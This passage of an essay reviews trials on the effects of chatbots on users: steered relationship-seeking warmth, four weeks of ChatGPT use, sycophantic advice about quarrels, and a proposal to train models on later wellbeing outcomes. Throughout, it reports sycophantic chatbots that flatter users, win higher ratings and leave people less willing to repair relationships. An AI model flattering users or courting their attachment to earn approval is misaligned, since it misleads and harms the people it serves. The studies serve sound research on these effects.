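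Separate questions of this kind could at least stop a comforting tone from counting as evidence of good advice. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for well-being, says that ratings from single sessions reward agreement and validation over longer-run outcomes. But a rater's opinion about the long term is still a forecast. Liang and colleagues would call it a foresight value with a longer horizon, and a confident, misleading reply can inflate it just as easily. The preference for GPT-4o doesn't show that its advice was better for the people who had asked for it, because no one followed up with them.

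Real outcomes would settle such questions, but researchers rarely show them to participants. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies in which people made decisions with help from AI. Researchers told participants the outcomes of their decisions in only six of the studies.

Companies could collect real hindsight feedback on purchases fairly easily. A shop knows which customers returned a television, and it can ask the others about the chatbot's advice a month after delivery. The shop would have to wait for the answers, but the feedback would not depend on a world model that could be wrong. Customers who still believed a false claim would keep giving good ratings, though the shop could check the televisions' specifications itself.

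## Trials of what chatbots do to their users over weeks

Later outcomes take time to collect, so they are worth collecting only if they differ from users' immediate ratings. Liang and colleagues found such a difference in real people, but their later outcome came moments after the conversation and concerned a fictional purchase. Other researchers have randomly assigned people to different chatbots and followed them for days or weeks.

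### Five doses of friendliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with its user. At one extreme it joked, claimed to have feelings and past experiences, and disclosed more as the weeks went by, while at the other it was cold and formal.

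The researchers could have written separate instructions for each version, but users can often talk a chatbot out of its instructions. They used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × v

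They found v by collecting about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one not, and using a variant of DPO that adjusts v and leaves the model unchanged. The multiplier λ sets the dose, and the trial used values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 gives the ordinary behaviour of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers also simulated users who demanded a different style, for example by telling the chatbot to act more like a tool. Models that relied on prompts shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models, at doses slightly beyond those in the trial, shifted by less than 0.25.

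The trial enrolled a sample of 2,028 UK adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. About 400 people got each dose. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They rated each conversation, answered questions about attachment every Friday, and completed standard wellbeing questionnaires at the start and end.

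The main comparison is between the two warm doses and the two cold ones. All the measures in this table run from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Warm doses minus cold doses |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

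In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, both because people tired of the warm versions and because they came to like the cold ones better. A developer who collected ratings only from first conversations would therefore overestimate the appeal of warmth almost threefold.

Extending the horizon to four weeks would have reduced the reward for warmth, but the same developer would still have chosen a warm version. The gap was closing by about 0.36 points per session, and at that rate it would have taken roughly another 12 sessions to disappear.

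Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because people disliked a machine that claimed too much. Kirk and colleagues also had a language model score the warmth of 100 chatbots released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, and scores were rising towards 0.5, the dose that produced the most attachment.

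### Wanting more and liking less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. The two usually occur together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild form of this wanting without liking. Over the month, sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose in every group, and faster with the warm versions, while the feeling of being understood declined.

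Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, the researchers told them the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. In a separate study, people who had only one session with the chatbot had about half the odds of saying goodbye, which implies a rate of roughly 28%. The warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall.

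The researchers then fitted a straight line to each person's liking and another to their sadness. For 23% of people, liking fell while sadness rose, a pattern that the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. To express the effect of warmth, they used the number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share with the pattern in the warm group − share in the cold group)

The result was 23, so warmth added about 4 percentage points. Comparing people who discussed personal matters with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one gave 11, or about 9 points. These figures are less alarming than the name suggests, because the classification uses only the direction of each line. Someone whose liking for the chatbot barely fell counts the same as someone who came to dislike it and could not stop thinking about it.

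Average emotional health was the same for users of the warm and cold versions (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05), so a substantial average effect of warmth over a month is unlikely in either direction. Social health showed no clear difference either. People who spent the month discussing personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations, although they had found the first conversations more engaging.

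In this trial, immediate liking predicted neither a benefit nor measurable harm to wellbeing. A reward based on the wellbeing questionnaires would have been almost the same for a warm chatbot and a cold one. To prefer the cold one, a developer would have to consider attachment to a chatbot bad in itself or expect it to cause harm later.

The trial can't show whether such harm follows, because it lasted a month and people talked for only a few minutes a day. It also paid them to return, so it can't show whether attachment would have brought them back. The model became more sycophantic as it became warmer, with its score on tests of sycophancy rising from 37% to 89% as λ rose from −1.5 to 1.5. The people with only one session came from a separate study, so the comparison between them and the daily users wasn't randomised.

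Giving a chatbot memory of its users had little effect on most outcomes in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial at Google DeepMind. The researchers assigned 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot that had no information about them, one that remembered earlier sessions, or one that had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful and competent they found it, came more from repeated use than from personalisation. The kind of personalisation did affect how much people disclosed and how they received advice. The researchers excluded anyone who missed a session, so the results cover only people willing to keep using the chatbot. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it is hard to separate the effect of repeated use from the effect of answering the same questions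 five days in a row.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of ordinary ChatGPT features by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes of conversation (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or anything the person liked). The trial measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use.

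The revised report of the trial found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The first version, from March 2025, had drawn firmer conclusions about the conditions. Fang and colleagues reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, and that people assigned to personal topics were lonelier. These comparisons adjusted for time spent, which the assigned condition had itself affected. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4. Adjusting for something the treatment changes means comparing groups that are no longer alike. A text user who chats for ten minutes a day is more unusual than a voice user who does so, and may have been lonelier to begin with.

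The link between heavy use and loneliness has a similar problem. The researchers controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but later changes in their lives could still explain the link. If a woman's relationship ends in the second week, she may become lonelier and spend her evenings talking to ChatGPT, and her data will look as if the chatbot had made her lonely. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* says that these correlations are not causal.

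The random assignment offers a weak test of whether extra use causes harm. People with the engaging voice talked about 40% longer than people with text. If the extra minutes did serious harm, the voice group should have ended the month worse off, and the trial detected no difference. But two minutes a day is a small increase, and something about the voice could have offset any harm. To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use the chatbot, for example by capping some people's time.

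The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall. In a parallel analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, OpenAI and the Media Lab found that emotionally expressive use was rare and concentrated in a small group of heavy users, so an average across all users can easily fail to reflect them.

### Advice that takes the user's side

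There is clearer evidence that people approve of flattery even when it works against them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants read about a quarrel and imagined being the person whom online commenters had judged to be at fault. They then read a reply that either endorsed or questioned what that person had done. In the second, 800 people described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

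The table gives the effect of sycophancy on seven-point scales, with the change relative to the other group in brackets:

| Measure | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −0.49 (10%) |

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training on any of these three measures would favour the advice that made people less ready to apologise. The sycophantic replies may have had this effect because they mentioned the other person and that person's point of view much less often.

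Each participant had only one session, and the researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. In the second experiment nobody heard the other side, so some participants may have been right to stand their ground.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, all built on GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which the chatbot's agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

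People found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful, felt better after talking to it and felt more understood by it, increasingly so as the weeks passed. They said it understood them almost as well as the people in their lives did, with a gap of 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for the neutral chatbot. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot were, at 5.51 points against 5.70. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random user of the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than a random user of the neutral one about 56 times in 100.

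The effect on social satisfaction was small. The groups spent similar amounts of time with other people, and their emotional wellbeing did not differ. The researchers had classed social satisfaction as an exploratory outcome before they started, so the finding needs repeating. They measured it in weekly surveys that the group without a chatbot did not take, so they can't say whether sycophancy made people less satisfied than they would have been with no chatbot.

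Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling easily understood by a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. The loss of satisfaction was associated with a narrower gap between how well people felt the chatbot understood them and how well they felt other humans did. But the researchers randomised only the chatbot, so someone already falling out with friends could show the same pattern. A further experiment with 1,099 people made one alternative explanation less likely, because a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not lead people to blame the other person more.

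### Help that lasts and help that doesn't

School exams measure what people have learned, which is easier to interpret than how they feel. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classes at a Turkish high school, with nearly a thousand students in all, to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, or only their books and notes.

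| Group | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Chatbot that gave hints | +127% | About the same |

A developer who rewarded success in practice would have favored the version with hints, which was indeed the better of the two chatbots. But the developer would also have concluded from the practice scores that either chatbot was far better than none, and the exam results contradicted this. Students took the exams soon after practice, so the trial provides little evidence of what they remembered months later.

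Chatbots can also benefit their users. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a wellbeing app, with students over a semester. By the sixth week, students assigned to the app reported 0.33 standard deviations more positive emotion than the control group, and their loneliness had fallen faster. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, even those who hardly used it, which reduces the risk of crediting the app for the good habits of its most enthusiastic users. The researchers suspect that the app helped by urging people to do things away from the screen, such as thanking somebody, but the trial didn't test that advice separately from the rest of the app.

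Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared daily contact with a highly supportive chatbot to daily contact with a randomly chosen human peer, in a study cited in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Among new college students, only texting with the human had a significant effect on loneliness, according to 404 Media. That doesn't prove the two effects differ, but the study doesn't support rewarding a chatbot for supportive talk in the hope of reducing loneliness.

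### A mode rewarded for later outcomes

These trials test existing chatbots. *Position*, the 2026 paper on optimising language models for wellbeing, proposes training on such outcomes directly. Every provider would offer at least one widely available opt-in mode, trained and evaluated on later results such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's own goals. Ordinary training would remain the default for tasks like coding and summarising, where people can judge a reply at once.

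Users would choose the assistant's role. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges the user when it matters. When the assistant disagrees, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's stated goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or change its role.

The paper's example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply on any one evening, and a rater would like it. Repeated for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, but raters who judge one reply at a time would not penalise it for that.

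*Position* describes three signals, each more expensive than the last, that could be used to train assistants on their long-run effects. The cheapest scores a single reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view. Researchers would first have to check that these features lead to better outcomes, since they are only surrogates. The most expensive compares whole conversations by how people later felt about the results.

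Between them lies a value model, which predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. Developers can reward each reply for improving the forecast:

extra reward = γ × forecast after the reply − forecast before it

If a question raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6, the assistant earns an extra reward of about 0.1 immediately, without waiting a month. If the forecast is set to zero once the real outcome is known, the discounted extra rewards over a conversation cancel out, except for the first forecast, which the assistant can't influence. The extra rewards therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best. They also don't determine which outcome developers should reward, as *Position* acknowledges.

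### Noise and privacy

Critics doubt that anyone can measure the outcome well enough, and the effects in these trials suggest how hard it would be. By the usual statistical standards, an experimenter needs about 400 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.20 standard deviations in a survey answer. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 6,300 per group, though adjusting for people's starting scores can reduce that number. A large provider could find enough people to compare two finished models. Training a model on the outcome is harder, because the developer also has to work out which of thousands of replies made the difference.

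Tracking people for that long also raises a privacy problem, because the provider has to connect, for example, what someone said about their marriage with how the marriage went. *Position* argues that follow-ups should be voluntary and collect as little data as possible, and that providers should first use them to evaluate models, and only later to train models if the follow-ups prove valid. It adds that companies already shape people's lives by optimising for engagement and retention, and don't audit the results.

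Voluntary follow-ups have their own bias. Kirk and colleagues paid their participants and kept 91% of those who started the daily conversations. A provider that sends an unpaid survey a month later will hear from a smaller share of people, and probably least from those who gave up on the assistant or whose lives got worse.

### Who decides what is good for the user

The objection from paternalism is that a company would be deciding how people ought to live. *Position* invites this objection by comparing the assistant to a parent who doesn't give a child candy every time the child asks. Its comparisons to a therapist and a mentor are better, since adults choose these people and can leave them. The paper similarly replies that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and can switch back. It acknowledges that defaults and labels can still steer people, and says these should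 be audited too.

The right to leave protects users against coercion, but it doesn't determine which outcomes are good. Cheng and colleagues treated willingness to repair a relationship as desirable. It usually is, but it may be undesirable for a woman trying to leave a violent partner. *Position* avoids committing to one theory of wellbeing and suggests using established questionnaires and measures suited to the decision at hand.

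Measuring users' own regret leaves the judgment to them, but the assistant can influence that judgment. If a chatbot convinces a man that he was right to cut off his brother, he won't regret it. Sycophancy increased this kind of conviction, so rewarding low regret could favour the flattery it was meant to prevent. Hindsight ratings can have the same problem when the advice shapes the rating. Developers would need a measure that doesn't depend on the user's account, such as whether the brothers are speaking, but they would then again have to decide whether the brothers should be speaking.

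Others object that people don't want such an assistant, and that a company that offers one will seem intrusive. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try their three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. The researchers conclude that letting users choose a style is unlikely to be enough.

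The result is weaker evidence against an opt-in mode than it first appears. People chose after three exchanges with each chatbot, without being told how the styles might affect them over time, and 45% still chose one of the other two. Someone who picks "coach" from a menu decides in advance, much as people pay for a gym before they feel like going. The trial by Kirk and colleagues also suggests that people come to like a less ingratiating chatbot as they use it. However, the users who would benefit most from being challenged may be the least likely to choose such a mode.

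A simpler alternative is to leave training unchanged and add the coach through instructions and design. *Position* replies that a model trained for approval will keep tending to seek it despite its instructions. The test with simulated users supports this, because prompted models changed their manner when users demanded it and steered ones did not. A coach that starts flattering users as soon as they complain would be of little use. But the steered models' firmness also makes the paternalism objection harder to answer, since a model that resists a user's pleading may also resist a considered request to stop.
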